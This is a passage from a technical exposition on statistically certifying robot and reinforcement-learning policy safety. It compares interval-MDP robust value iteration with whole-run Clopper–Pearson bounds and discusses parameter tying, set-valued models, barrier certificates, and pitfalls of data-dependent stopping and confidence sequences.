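The confidence level doesn't depend on the number of steps, because a run of a thousand steps uses the same intervals as a run of three. When the tester has recorded actions, the condition on the rows also doesn't depend on the policy. One data set can therefore certify any number of policies at the same confidence level, including one that an engineer picked after looking at the data.

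For the delivery robot, 1,000 clean visits to each stage gave an upper bound of 0.00409 on each collision probability, with α = 0.05 divided among the three stages. The adversary sets all three probabilities to this bound. The values then build up from the lobby backwards:

| Steps left | Yard | Corridor | Lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9959 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9918 | 0.9959 |
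| 3 | 0.9878 | 0.9918 | 0.9959 |

The last entry for the yard is (1 − 0.00409)³ = 0.9878, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the robot delivers its parcel safely in at least 98.78% of its runs. The figure would be the same if the model also allowed the robot to get stuck, because each stage's record would then give a lower bound of 1 − 0.00409 on the probability of moving on. With exactly three steps available, a delay prevents delivery in time, so it counts as a failure just as a collision does.

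You can solve a model of this size with a pocket calculator. For larger ones, the model checkers PRISM and Storm solve IMDPs, and Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, mention fast implementations in C++ and Julia. The amount of computation grows slowly with the size of the model. The adversary ranks successors by the same values at every state, so a program can sort the states once per step and then make a single pass through each row.

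### Runs without a time limit

If a task has no natural deadline, the tester can let k grow to bound the probability that the robot ever arrives. Vₖ never decreases as k grows, and every Vₖ is a valid lower bound on that probability, so the tester can safely stop after any number of rounds. However, the bound may never rise above 0.

Suppose an automatic door stands between the corridor and the lobby. At each step it opens with probability q, and otherwise the robot waits where nothing can hit it. For any q above 0, the robot eventually gets through with probability 1. But if the tester's interval for q starts at 0, the adversary picks q = 0 and the robot waits forever, so the worst-case probability of getting through is 0. Any positive lower bound, even 0.00001, would raise it to 1. A deadline of h steps removes this jump, because the probability of getting through is then 1 − (1 − q)ʰ,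 which grows smoothly from 0 as q does.

A Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 0 only if the tester never saw the door open. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, prove that no better statistical method can get around this. Their example has a state that repeats itself with probability 1 − ε and moves on to the target with probability ε. Until the tester has seen the move to the target, the data look exactly like data from a system in which that move is impossible. To see it with probability 1 − δ takes at least

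ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

samples from that state. At 95% confidence this is about three million samples if ε is one in a million, and the tester doesn't know ε. So no number of samples that depends only on the size of the model and the confidence level is enough.

Knowledge of the transition graph can supply what the samples lack. If the tester knows from the building's plans that the door sometimes opens, they can set the lower bound on q to a tiny positive number instead of 0, which Schnitzer and colleagues describe as common practice. Bahmani and colleagues call an IMDP stable if every transition has either a positive lower bound or an upper bound of 0. In a stable IMDP, the adversary can make transitions rare but cannot remove them, so a loop that has an exit always keeps one.

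This rescue works only if waiting is harmless. Suppose a forklift hits the waiting robot with probability c per step. The robot then gets through with probability

q / (q + c),

and the adversary combines the lowest q with the highest c. If c can be as high as 0.004, a lower bound of 0.2 on q gives 0.98, while a lower bound of 0.00001 gives 0.0025. Knowing that the door opens sometimes is of little use in this case, and the tester needs evidence of how often it does.

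Akshay and colleagues recover a guarantee by assuming a known p_min, which is as hard to justify for a physical robot here as it was for unseen collisions. They also cite earlier work on learning policies for goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Guarantees of this kind are possible for exactly those goals whose outcome is settled within a fixed number of steps. A tester who can name a reasonable deadline should therefore include it in the certificate.

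### Why separate intervals are too pessimistic

In the robot's worst case, all three stages have a collision probability of 0.00409. A stage with that probability has a 1.67% chance of completing 1,000 visits without a collision, so each value alone is barely compatible with the data. If the visits are independent, the chance that all three stages have clean records is 0.0167³, or about 5 in a million. The data all but rule out this combination, but the adversary can still choose it because the model only requires each probability to lie within its own interval.

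The gap widens if the transition probabilities have a common cause. Suppose the robot collides only when its distance sensor drops out, and the sensor does so with the same unknown probability θ at every stage. The 3,000 visits are then 3,000 trials of one event, again assuming independence. The tester needs a single bound, which can use all of α:

1 − 0.05^(1/3000) = 0.0010.

Pooling raises the certificate from 0.9878 to 0.9970 without any new data. Researchers call this parameter tying, and it works only if the probabilities are exactly equal.

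The method of Schnitzer and colleagues also handles probabilities that differ but depend on the same parameters. Suppose the collision probability is θ in the yard and the lobby but 2θ in the corridor, which has twice as many blind corners. The corridor's interval gives 2θ ≤ 0.00409, so θ is at most 0.00204, half the bound that either of the other stages gets from its own records. Without pooling, the certificate becomes (1 − 0.00204)² × (1 − 0.00409) = 0.9918.

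Their main example is a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a command arrives is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels and the weights v₁ and v₂ depend in a known way on the rover's position. The interval [l, u] for one position gives

l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u,

which is a strip in the plane of θ₁ and θ₂. With probability at least 1 − α, the true pair lies in all the strips at once. Their intersection can be much smaller than any one strip, and it also narrows the probabilities at positions where the tester has no data.

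Requiring the adversary to pick one pair (θ₁, θ₂) for the whole run would give the tightest bound, but finding the best policy against such an adversary is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore loosen this requirement in two ways. In one version, the adversary may pick a new pair from the intersection at every state and action, which requires solving a linear program for each state-action pair in every round. The other version needs less computation. It computes the lowest and highest values of each transition probability over the intersection once, and uses them as the intervals of an ordinary IMDP. Both versions still contain the true model whenever the original intervals do, so the proof by induction applies to them.

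To measure the gain, they drew 100,000 trajectories from each of their simulated models under uniformly random actions. They then bounded the performance of one fixed policy, the best one for the true model, at 99.9% confidence. These are the lower and upper bounds on its success probability in the smallest versions of two models:

| Model | Separate intervals | Narrowed intervals | New parameters at each state |
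|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 | 0.725 to 0.761 |
| Mars rover | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 | no result within 2 hours |

The separate intervals already included pooling of equal probabilities, so the table shows only what the new method adds. For the rover, it raised the lower bound from an uninformative 0 to 0.488, and the computation took 115 seconds instead of 92. A shortcut that takes even less computation keeps only a separate range for each parameter and ignores how the parameters constrain one another. It can give worse bounds than the plain intervals. On one model, its upper bound on an expected reward was 5,422, compared with 49.3 from the plain intervals.

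In all these tests the researchers knew the formulas that connect the probabilities, because they had built the models, but an engineer has to assume them. If the formulas are wrong, the strips may have no point in common. With correct formulas this happens with probability at most α, so an empty intersection is evidence that the formulas are wrong. When the intersection is empty, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest going back to the original intervals. The tester should then recompute those intervals without pooling, since pooling relies on the same formulas. Wrong formulas can also go unnoticed, because with little data the strips are wide and overlap easily, and the certificate may then be too high.

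### Bounds on groups of successors

Separate intervals also lose information within a single row. Gracia and Lahijanian show this with a system whose equations and noise distribution they know, so they can calculate the intervals instead of estimating them from counts. The state space has six regions, s₁ to s₆, and the noise falls into one of five ranges, each with probability 1/5. From s₁, noise in the first range moves the system to s₁ or s₂, noise in the second moves it to s₂ or s₃, and so on up to s₅ or s₆.

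No single region is certain to receive any probability, so all six lower bounds are 0. The upper bounds are 1/5 for s₁ and s₆ and 2/5 for the regions between them. The adversary can put 1/5 on s₁ and 2/5 each on s₂ and s₃, leaving nothing for s₅ and s₆. The real system can't do this, because the last noise range always takes it to s₅ or s₆. If these two regions were the goal, the IMDP would give a one-step lower bound of 0, though the system reaches them with probability at least 1/5.

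One remedy is to add bounds on sums, in this case μ(s₅) + μ(s₆) ≥ 1/5. The adversary can then no longer fill successors in order and has to solve a general linear program. Gracia and Lahijanian prefer a set-valued MDP, which keeps the exact probability of each noise range and lets the adversary decide only where in the corresponding group of regions the system lands. The minimum becomes

Σ over noise ranges c of Pr(c) · min over s′ in group c of Vₖ(s′),

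which needs no linear program. They prove that, for the same division into regions and noise ranges, this is at least as tight as bounds on sums, whichever groups the analyst chooses for those.

In their test with a simulated wheeled vehicle and 901 regions, the lower bound on the success probability, averaged over 100 starting regions, was 0.645 with plain intervals, 0.907 with bounds on sums and 0.923 with the set-valued model. Each method also produced its own controller, so the controllers may account for a small part of the difference. A four-room temperature regulation problem avoids this by using a fixed controller. There the average lower bound rose from 0.857 to 0.975, while the time to compute the bounds rose from 1.1 to 6.8 minutes. The temperature controller never failed in simulation, so even the 0.975 bound was conservative.

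A finer division into regions helps plain intervals too. With 5,626 regions instead of 901, their average for the vehicle was 0.957, against 0.984 for the set-valued model. But Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) prove that, under mild conditions on the system, set-valued bounds converge to the true probability as the regions shrink, and that interval models built this way have no such guarantee.

A tester who only counts outcomes doesn't know the noise distribution, so they cannot build the set-valued model. They can still bound the total probability of a group of successors, because the number of visits that ended anywhere in the group is also a binomial count and gets its own Clopper–Pearson interval. In the earlier row with 100 successors, the adversary could move 0.38 of the probability to the troublesome half under separate intervals and 0.19 under the L1 ball. Adding one interval for that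 half reduces this to less than 0.06, even though α now has to cover 101 intervals instead of 100. The tester must choose the group before seeing the data, for the same reason they must choose between one-sided and two-sided bounds in advance.

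## Why not simply count successful runs?

A tester who only wants p, the probability that a run reaches the goal safely, can skip both the intervals for single transitions and the adversary. They label each run a success or a failure and put one Clopper–Pearson bound on the total. With k failures in n independent runs, the lower bound on p is

1 − β = the α-quantile of Beta(n − k, k + 1),

which equals α^(1/n) if no run failed. For the delivery robot's 1,000 clean runs this gives 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.9970, against 0.9878 from the IMDP.

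Statistical model checking began with counts of this kind, and *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) calls the technique very efficient for Markov chains with a limit on the number of steps. The bound doesn't require a Markov chain. If a knock in the yard bends a wheel and raises the risk in the corridor, the count includes the collisions that result. The tester defines no states, so there is no need to assume that the states are adequate. The runs still have to be independent, and the conditions of use have to match those of the test.

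### Where the IMDP loses precision

From the same 1,000 runs, the IMDP gives an upper bound of 0.0122 on the failure probability, about four times the 0.0030 from counting whole runs. A factor of three comes from the adversary setting all three stages to their upper bounds at once. The rest comes from dividing α among the stages, which replaces ln(1/α) = 3.00 with ln(3/α) = 4.09.

Pooling the three stages also gave 0.9970, but only on the assumption that their collision probabilities were equal. Whole runs make this assumption unnecessary. If the probabilities are c₁, c₂ and c₃, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is

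( (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃) )¹⁰⁰⁰ = p¹⁰⁰⁰,

so a clean record limits the product directly, however the risk is spread over the stages.

The difference grows with the length of the task. For a task with m stages and 1,000 clean runs, the IMDP certifies (α/m)^(m/1000), while the whole-run bound stays the same:

| Stages | IMDP | Whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.948 | 0.997 |
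| 100 | 0.468 | 0.997 |

A tester who is unsure which method will do better can compute both bounds from the same data and report the higher one, provided they assigned half of α to each beforehand. For the robot, splitting α lowers the whole-run bound only from 0.9970 to 0.9963.

### When a crash takes two failures

Suppose the robot has a main brake and an emergency brake, and it crashes only if the main brake fails during a run and the emergency brake then fails too. Driving on the emergency brake alone is a degraded state. Write d for the probability that a run enters this state and f for the probability of a crash from there, so that the crash probability is d × f. The tester makes 1,000 trials of each step without a failure and splits α = 0.05 in two. Each probability then has an upper bound of 1 − 0.025^(1/1000) = 0.00368, and the bound on a crash is

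0.00368² = 0.0000136.

Two thousand clean whole runs give a bound of 0.0015, which is 110 times the product. To match the product, the tester would need about 221,000 clean whole runs. The product shrinks with the square of the number of trials, because doubling the trials halves both factors.

This gain depends on being able to start the robot in the degraded state. Meggendorfer and colleagues distinguish testers who can sample any state and action, testers who can restart only from the initial state, and testers who have a fixed set of past data. A tester who can restart only from the yard and sees 2,000 clean runs never sees the emergency brake in use. They cannot rule out that f is 1, so the IMDP bound on a crash is 0.0018, slightly worse than the whole-run bound. Even if the main brake failed once in 1,000 runs, collecting 1,000 trials of the emergency brake would take about a million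 runs.

The degraded state must also be realistic. Suppose a tester cuts the cable to the main brake on a dry day, but in use the main brake fails mostly in heavy rain, when the emergency brake fails half the time. With d = 0.001, which 1,000 clean trials don't rule out, the crash probability would be 0.0005, or 37 times the certified bound.

A power cut that disables both brakes at once would be a direct path to a crash. If the tester allows for such a path and bounds its probability from 1,000 clean trials, with α now split in three, that bound alone is 0.0041, which removes the advantage over counting whole runs. The tester therefore has to rule out the direct path using knowledge of the design, such as the fact that the brakes have separate power supplies and share no other parts.

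### Other questions about the same robot

Robust value iteration produces a bound for every state, so it already gives separate certificates for deliveries that start in the corridor and in the lobby. Counting successful runs gives a bound only for the mix of starting points used in the test. Certifying each starting point separately by counting would require a separate set of runs and a share of α for each one.

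The intervals don't depend on the goal either, as Meggendorfer and colleagues point out, so a tester can answer a new question without new data. But a tester who counts whole runs can do this too, by keeping the trajectories and relabeling them, for instance to count how often the robot reached the lobby. The whole-run method only requires that the questions be listed in advance and that α cover all of them. If every run succeeds on every question, the list could contain 10,800 questions before each whole-run bound became as loose as the IMDP's 0.9878. The IMDP's advantage is therefore that it can also answer questions that weren't listed in advance.

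Unresolved choices are a stronger reason to build a model. If a human dispatcher decides which of two doors the robot uses, counting whole runs averages over the decisions the dispatcher made during the test. With an IMDP that has separate rows for the two doors, the analysis can assume the worse decision each time. A tester could also try dispatching rules at random and count runs under each. But Meggendorfer and colleagues warn that such methods come close to the best achievable value only if good strategies are frequent, and a search for the worst rule has the same difficulty if dangerous rules are rare. Methods that learn values without estimating transitions can give guarantees for runs without a time limit, but according to *PAC Statistical Model Checking*, one of them would have to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before its first update, even on some Markov chains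 with 12 states.

### Acceptance tests on whole episodes

GS and colleagues use whole-run bounds throughout CORE-RL because a buyer who can't inspect a policy has little other evidence to judge it by. They trained policies for three simulated robots (an ant-like walker, a car and a point-shaped robot), using four learning algorithms for each, and ran 10,000 episodes of every policy in each test setting. A policy passed if, at 90% confidence, its failure probability was at most 5%. Without added noise, only two of the twelve policies passed.

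One of the car policies narrowly failed certification. It missed its goal in 1.64% of episodes and exceeded its safety budget in 3.00%, and it would have passed on either criterion alone. It failed at least one criterion in 4.60% of episodes, with an upper bound of 5.10%. The researchers had divided the 10% error allowance among nine combinations of sensor and motor noise. Without this division, the upper bound would have been 4.88%, and a buyer who had decided in advance to certify only the noise-free setting would have accepted the policy.

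The result also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. For the point robot's safest policy under small adversarial disturbances, the upper bound, averaged over nine settings, is 3.3% with a safety budget of 100 but 47.5% with a budget of 25, the limit used in training. Random sensor noise scaled to 5% of the sensor range has a similarly large effect, raising the same policy's failure rate from 2.9% to 38.9%. The buyer could not have predicted this increase from the noise-free runs.

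GS and colleagues also calculate the minimum number of episodes a buyer needs to certify a 5% failure limit at 90% confidence: 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 2,275 with a hundred. They suggest sampling adaptively, by adding episodes only while certification remains feasible. This conflicts with the Clopper–Pearson bound, which assumes a fixed sample size. A buyer who checks after 45, 77 and 105 episodes, and accepts at the first check the policy passes, has about an 18% chance of accepting a policy that fails slightly more than 5% of the time, instead of 10%. To keep the error at 10%, the buyer can fix the checkpoints in advance and divide α among them.

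### Fifty runs on a real robot

Tests on hardware are much smaller. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) studies robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations, where researchers commonly report results from fewer than 50 runs. Their robot was trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With unfamiliar objects on the table, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, which gives a lower bound of 0.641 on its success rate at 95% confidence. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, which gives a bound of 0.035. Vincent and colleagues state that each bound is valid only for the environment where the runs took place.

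They improve on Clopper–Pearson by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This smooths out the jumps between whole numbers, so the coverage is exactly 95%, and no other lower bound with this coverage underestimates the true success rate p by less on average. With 50 runs, the average shortfall is at most 0.118 for any p. The plain Clopper–Pearson bounds for the two settings are 0.640 and 0.028, so the improvement is small in the first and noticeable in the second. The random number is awkward for a safety certificate, though, because two testers who both see 4 successes in 50 runs can report different bounds, anywhere between 0.028 and 0.040, and a tester who redraws the number until the bound looks good enough loses the guarantee.

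To check the coverage in simulation, they computed 100 bounds for each of five tasks, each from 40 runs, and compared them with a success rate estimated from 1,000 runs. For each task, between 90 and 97 of the bounds were correct. The result of 90 is not strong evidence that coverage is below 95%, since at a true coverage of 95%, at least one of five such experiments would give 90 or fewer correct bounds about 13% of the time.

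Vincent and colleagues advise writing a test plan before testing that specifies the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions, to keep the runs i.i.d. They also warn against testing while the light changes at sunset. These precautions apply to any certificate based on samples, but when each run gets a single label, the tester doesn't have to check whether transitions within a run are independent.

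### Evidence from separately tested components

A certificate for the whole robot loses its basis when the vendor changes any part of it. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines evidence about components instead. Each component has a contract, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee that must hold whenever the assumption does. The evidence for a contract can be a formal proof, a stated assumption, or simulated runs with a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, at confidence levels c₁ and c₂, then both hold with probability at least

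p₁ + p₂ − 1, at confidence c₁ × c₂,

provided the pieces of evidence are independent. After an update, the developer retests only the changed component. The bound falls as components accumulate, however. Ten components at 0.99 each give 0.90.

A second rule, the weak merge, splits the possible situations by whether some condition A holds. With p₁ as the bound when A holds and p₂ as the bound when it doesn't, the combined bound is

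p₁ · Pr(A) + p₂ · (1 − Pr(A)).

If A means that the main brake works, and a working main brake makes a crash impossible, then p₁ is 1 and the allowed failure probability is (1 − Pr(A)) × (1 − p₂), as in the brake example. Since Pr(A) is seldom known, the tool uses a simpler version. The developer proves that the system is safe whenever A holds, and the tool counts those situations as successes without simulating them.

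Vin and colleagues tried this on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. They assumed that its radar is accurate behind wide vehicles and its laser sensor is accurate in clear air, and proved that the car's distance estimate is accurate when both conditions hold. The car was behind a wide vehicle in clear air in 35% of the situations. After eight hours of simulation, the lower bound on the probability of keeping a safe distance was 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from testing the system as a whole. For a drone flying along a wall in wind, 53% of the situations needed no simulation, and the lower bound was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% from testing the whole system.

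The drone's allowed failure probability fell by half, roughly as expected when the same hours cover twice as many situations. Extra runs cannot explain the car's result, because its combined analysis did better after 15 minutes than whole-system testing did after eight hours. Much of that gain probably comes from the assumed sensor guarantees, since the method counts 35% of the situations as successes regardless of how they would turn out in simulation. If a manufacturer's guarantee is wrong, the bound may be too high. It may also be too high if the sensors behave differently in the real world, which Vin and colleagues leave to future work.

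### Bounding a function of the state

Barrier and supermartingale certificates rely on neither whole-run counts nor a finite set of states. The analyst looks for a function v that assigns a number to every state, including continuous positions and speeds. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, compare several sets of conditions for such functions. One of them requires

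v(s) ≤ E[ v(next state) ] for every safe state s outside the goal,
v(s) ≤ 1 in the goal, and v(s) ≤ 0 in unsafe states.

If every run eventually either reaches the goal or becomes unsafe, and v is bounded, then p is at least v(s₀). The average value of v cannot fall as the run proceeds, and at the end it is at most 1 after a success and at most 0 after a failure. So v(s₀) can't exceed the probability of success. (A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value, as is the case for 1 − v here.)

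The worst-case values of the robot's three stages satisfy these conditions as long as no collision probability exceeds its upper bound, so robust value iteration finds such a function for a finite model. For continuous states, the analyst has to verify the first inequality at every state. This normally requires the equations of motion and the distribution of the disturbances, which the analyst doesn't have when the neural policy can't be inspected and the building is unfamiliar.

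Some versions also impose conditions that a reach-avoid certificate doesn't need. Cao and colleagues discuss one that uses one function to bound the probability of ever leaving the safe set and another to prove steady progress towards the goal. The first function also covers the time after the system reaches the goal. If random disturbances are certain to push the system out of the safe set eventually, this version can certify only a success probability of 0, even if the system usually reaches its goal first.

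In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) construct barrier functions from sampled transitions alone. With a chosen confidence, their method guarantees that in at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the safe states, the system remains safe at the next step with probability at least 1 − α₂. They note that guarantees over many steps usually need further knowledge, such as a limit on how quickly the system's behaviour changes between neighbouring states. They propose applying the one-step guarantee again at each step while the system runs. But even if it held in every state with α₂ = 0.001, the guaranteed probability of 100 safe steps would be only about 0.90. The guarantee also leaves out a small fraction of states, and a robot may spend most of its time in them.

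## Are transitions from the same trajectories independent samples?

Counting the outcomes of whole runs uses one sample per run, so it requires only that the runs be independent. The IMDP uses several samples from each run, and these samples depend on each other, because the delivery robot can reach the lobby only if it first gets through the corridor. Yet the certificate assumed that 1,000 moves out of the corridor were independent and had the same outcome probabilities.

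The Markov property justifies this. We can picture an endless stack of cards at each state, where each card names a next state drawn independently with that state's true transition probabilities. Whenever the robot reaches the state, it turns over the top card and moves to the state named on it. This produces runs with the same probabilities as the Markov chain, because in both the next state depends only on the current one. The cards in a stack are i.i.d., so the next states observed over repeated visits to one state are i.i.d. too. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) likewise describes the chain as restarting at each return to a state. *Markov chains revisited* (2020) proves that whole stretches of the path between returns are independent.

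If the tester recorded actions, there is one stack for each state-action pair. The policy may then use its entire history to choose an action, since that choice can't depend on the next card.

Transition counts can therefore come from one long run instead of many independent ones, provided the states include everything that affects the next transition. If they leave out something that persists, such as a bent wheel, the successors of a given state are generally no longer independent. *Countable Partially Exchangeable Mixtures* (2013) shows that they then form a hidden Markov process.

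### A number of visits that depends on the outcomes

Although the cards are i.i.d., the number the robot turns over is random and can depend on the outcomes written on them. Suppose the automatic door before the lobby opens with probability 0.2 at each step, and the robot waits until it does. Each run then has one opening in N attempts, so the observed frequency is 1/N. The average of this frequency over many runs is 0.40, twice the true probability, because the record ends as soon as the door opens, even if it opens early by luck. If the number of attempts were fixed in advance, the average would be exactly 0.20.

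Clopper–Pearson bounds happen to remain valid under this rule, but their proof doesn't cover it because it assumes a fixed n, and some other rules make the bounds invalid.

The delivery robot without the door does not have this problem because it passes through each stage at most once per run. The number of corridor visits therefore depends only on what happened in the yard. Given that number, the corridor's outcomes are ordinary binomial samples, and the tester can treat it as if it had been fixed in advance. In a task with loops, the tester can get the same result by keeping only the first visit to each state in each run.

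Both shortcuts assume that the number of runs is fixed and that nobody adjusts the policy between runs in response to the results. A fleet manager who sends robots down whichever corridor still looks doubtful violates the first assumption, because runs down each corridor then tend to stop when its record looks good.

Published methods don't always distinguish a random number of visits from a fixed one. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) puts the observed number of visits directly into Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes a fixed number. Its method halves the error allowance at each stage of learning, which accounts for the repeated stages but not for the random number of visits within a stage.

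### Stopping when the record looks good

A small example shows how much a data-dependent sample size can weaken a statistical guarantee. Suppose a tester wants to certify with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is below 1%. Accepting the robot after 299 trials with no failures is a valid plan, and so is accepting it after 473 trials with at most one failure. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, each plan accepts the robot with a probability just under 5%.

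Now suppose the tester starts with the shorter plan and, if it fails, carries on to 473 trials. The robot can pass with no failures in the first 299 trials, or with one failure there and none in the next 174. The probability of acceptance is

0.99²⁹⁹ + 299 · 0.01 · 0.99²⁹⁸ · 0.99¹⁷⁴ = 0.0495 + 0.0260 = 0.0756,

or about 7.6% instead of 5%. The final record, one failure in 473 trials, looks the same as it would under the longer plan. Only the tester's intentions at trial 299 differ, so a reader of the certificate can't detect the problem from the data.

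Every further checkpoint adds another chance to pass. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* proves that a tester who recomputes a Hoeffding or Clopper–Pearson interval after every sample, always with the full α, will eventually get an interval that excludes the true value. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that the observed frequency differs from the true probability by more than any fixed multiple of its standard error infinitely often.

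The paper finds this flaw in the correctness proofs of most published algorithms that alternate between sampling an MDP and solving the resulting IMDP until the answer is precise enough. However, the researchers could not make the implementations fail reliably, because Hoeffding's inequality is loose enough to leave a large safety margin. Switching to Clopper–Pearson to save samples removes much of that margin, so the flaw then matters more.

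A tester who wants two checkpoints can plan for them with a method by Frey, which Budde and colleagues describe. It lowers the error allowed at each checkpoint until the overall error is correct. In the example, allowing about 3.2% per checkpoint changes the plan to accepting after no failures in 342 trials or one failure in 525, and the probability of acceptance at a true failure rate of 1% falls to just under 5%. With a checkpoint after every sample, the calculation becomes very hard even for a few hundred samples.

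### Committing to the first n visits

If a simulator can start in any state, the tester can avoid random counts by drawing a fixed number n of successors for each row and resetting after each draw. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* samples this way. The reset must restore everything that affects the next step, which is difficult with a physical robot and impossible with old logs.

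*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) proposes a rule for logs whose visits the tester can't control. Before looking at any data, the tester chooses a number n for each row. The estimate uses only the first n visits to that row. If a row has fewer than n visits, the tester treats the row as unknown and lets the adversary choose any distribution over its possible successors.

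To prove that this works, take one row and a set A of successors, such as the unsafe ones. Let P(A) be the true probability of landing in A. Let Iₜ be 1 if step t is one of the first n visits to the row, and 0 otherwise. Now define

Zₜ = Iₜ · ( 1[sₜ₊₁ ∈ A] − P(A) ),

where the bracket 1[…] is 1 if the next state is in A and 0 if not. The value of Iₜ depends only on what happened before the successor was drawn. Given the past, Zₜ therefore has an average of 0, and the running sum of the Zₜ is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. It is like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The policy decides when to bet, but no rule for deciding when to bet makes a fair game profitable.

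Hoeffding's lemma limits how far the sum can stray. For any λ > 0, the average of exp(λZₜ), given the past, is at most exp(λ²Iₜ/8). At most n of the Iₜ equal 1, so the average of exp(λ ΣZₜ) is at most exp(λ²n/8). It follows that

Pr( ΣZₜ ≥ nε ) ≤ exp( λ²n/8 − λnε ) = exp( −2nε² ) for λ = 4ε.

If the row reached n visits, ΣZₜ / n is the observed frequency of A minus its true probability, and the bound on it is the same as for a fixed sample. Applying the bound to the complement of A gives the other direction. If the row had fewer than n visits, its confidence set is the set of all distributions, which contains the true row. Baheri and Wei then add up the error probabilities over all sets A, which yields Weissman's L1 ball, and over all rows.

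The rule also works with Clopper–Pearson bounds, and the proof using cards is shorter. The first n cards of a stack are n i.i.d. samples, whether or not the robot turns them all over. A bound computed from all of them is wrong with probability at most α. The tester uses this bound only if the robot has turned over all n cards, and otherwise uses the interval from 0 to 1, which can't be wrong. The error probability is therefore at most α.

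This shorter proof requires the same probabilities at every visit. Baheri and Wei's proof doesn't, because P(A) in the formula can be replaced by the probability of A given the past, and the result then bounds the average of these probabilities over the n visits. Clopper–Pearson bounds don't extend to this case. If the risk of a collision jumped after the first collision by the amount that makes the bound fail most often, the nominal 95% upper bound on the average risk over 1,000 visits would be too low in more than 7% of data sets. The extra error arises in much the same way as for the tester who carried on to 473 trials.

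If the delivery robot's tester commits to n = 1,000 visits per stage and one run ends with a collision in the yard, the corridor has only 999 visits. The corridor's row then becomes unknown, and the certificate for the whole run drops to 0. Committing to 990 visits avoids this and raises the upper bound for a clean corridor only from 0.00409 to 0.00413. If the number of visits is harder to predict, the tester can estimate it from a separate pilot test.

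Baheri and Wei tested this on a simulated grid with known probabilities, setting n at 70% of an even share of the data. Their shield had to forbid 50.5% of the available state-action pairs, compared with 25.5% if it could have used every sample. In 100 fresh data sets of 12,000 episodes each, the true risk never exceeded the certified bound. But the bound averaged 0.074 and the true risk only 0.008, so the test could hardly have revealed a small error in the statistics.

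### Bounds that hold at every sample size

The martingale argument can do more than this. If N is the number of visits so far, now without a cap, the quantity exp(λ ΣZₜ − λ²N/8) starts at 1 and never grows on average. Ville's inequality states that such a quantity, if it cannot be negative, has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. With probability at least 1 − α, the observed frequency therefore exceeds the true probability by less than

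λ/8 + ln(1/α) / (λN)

at every N simultaneously. If the tester chooses λ in advance to suit a planned number of visits n, this margin equals Hoeffding's at N = n. At half or twice that number, it is only 6% wider than Hoeffding's margin for a fixed sample of that size. A tester who uses Hoeffding's inequality therefore doesn't need to discard surplus visits or treat short rows as unknown.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − α, all contain the true value. *Universal Inference* (2019) notes that these intervals remain valid at any stopping time, and even at a sample size chosen in retrospect. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the upper bound falls below 1%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) proves that a tester who stops this way has at most an α probability of wrongly declaring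 a rate to be below the threshold.

For rare events, a version based on the binomial formula is tighter. After k failures in n trials, the tester compares how probable the data are under a candidate rate q and under a weighted average of all rates u:

M(q) = ∫ uᵏ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ w(u) du / ( qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ).

The tester chooses the weights w in advance, and they add up to 1. If q is the true rate, M(q) is a martingale that starts at 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The interval after n trials contains every q for which M(q) is still below 1/α. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) derives bounds of this kind from beta-distributed weights, and *Confidence Sequences* applies the idea to MDPs. The weights resemble a Bayesian prior, but a poor choice only makes the interval wider.

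With equal weights on all rates, a clean record of n trials gives the upper bound

U = 1 − ( α/(n + 1) )^(1/n) ≈ ( ln(1/α) + ln(n + 1) ) / n.

After 1,000 clean trials, this is 0.0099, more than three times the Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.0030. Better weights narrow this gap considerably. The last column below uses weights proportional to (1 − u)²⁹⁹, which favour failure rates of about 0.3%.

Trials needed to certify a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence:

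| Failures | One planned size | Two planned looks | Any time, equal weights | Any time, weights on low rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 342 | 984 | 380 |
| 1 | 473 | 525 | 1,262 | 635 |

A tester can also keep Clopper–Pearson bounds and divide α among an endless series of checkpoints, for example by using half of it at the first, a quarter at the second and so on. With a checkpoint every 100 trials, the upper bound for a record with no failures never falls below about 0.0069, because each halving of α offsets the benefit of the additional trials. If each gap between checkpoints is twice the previous one, the bound keeps falling towards 0.

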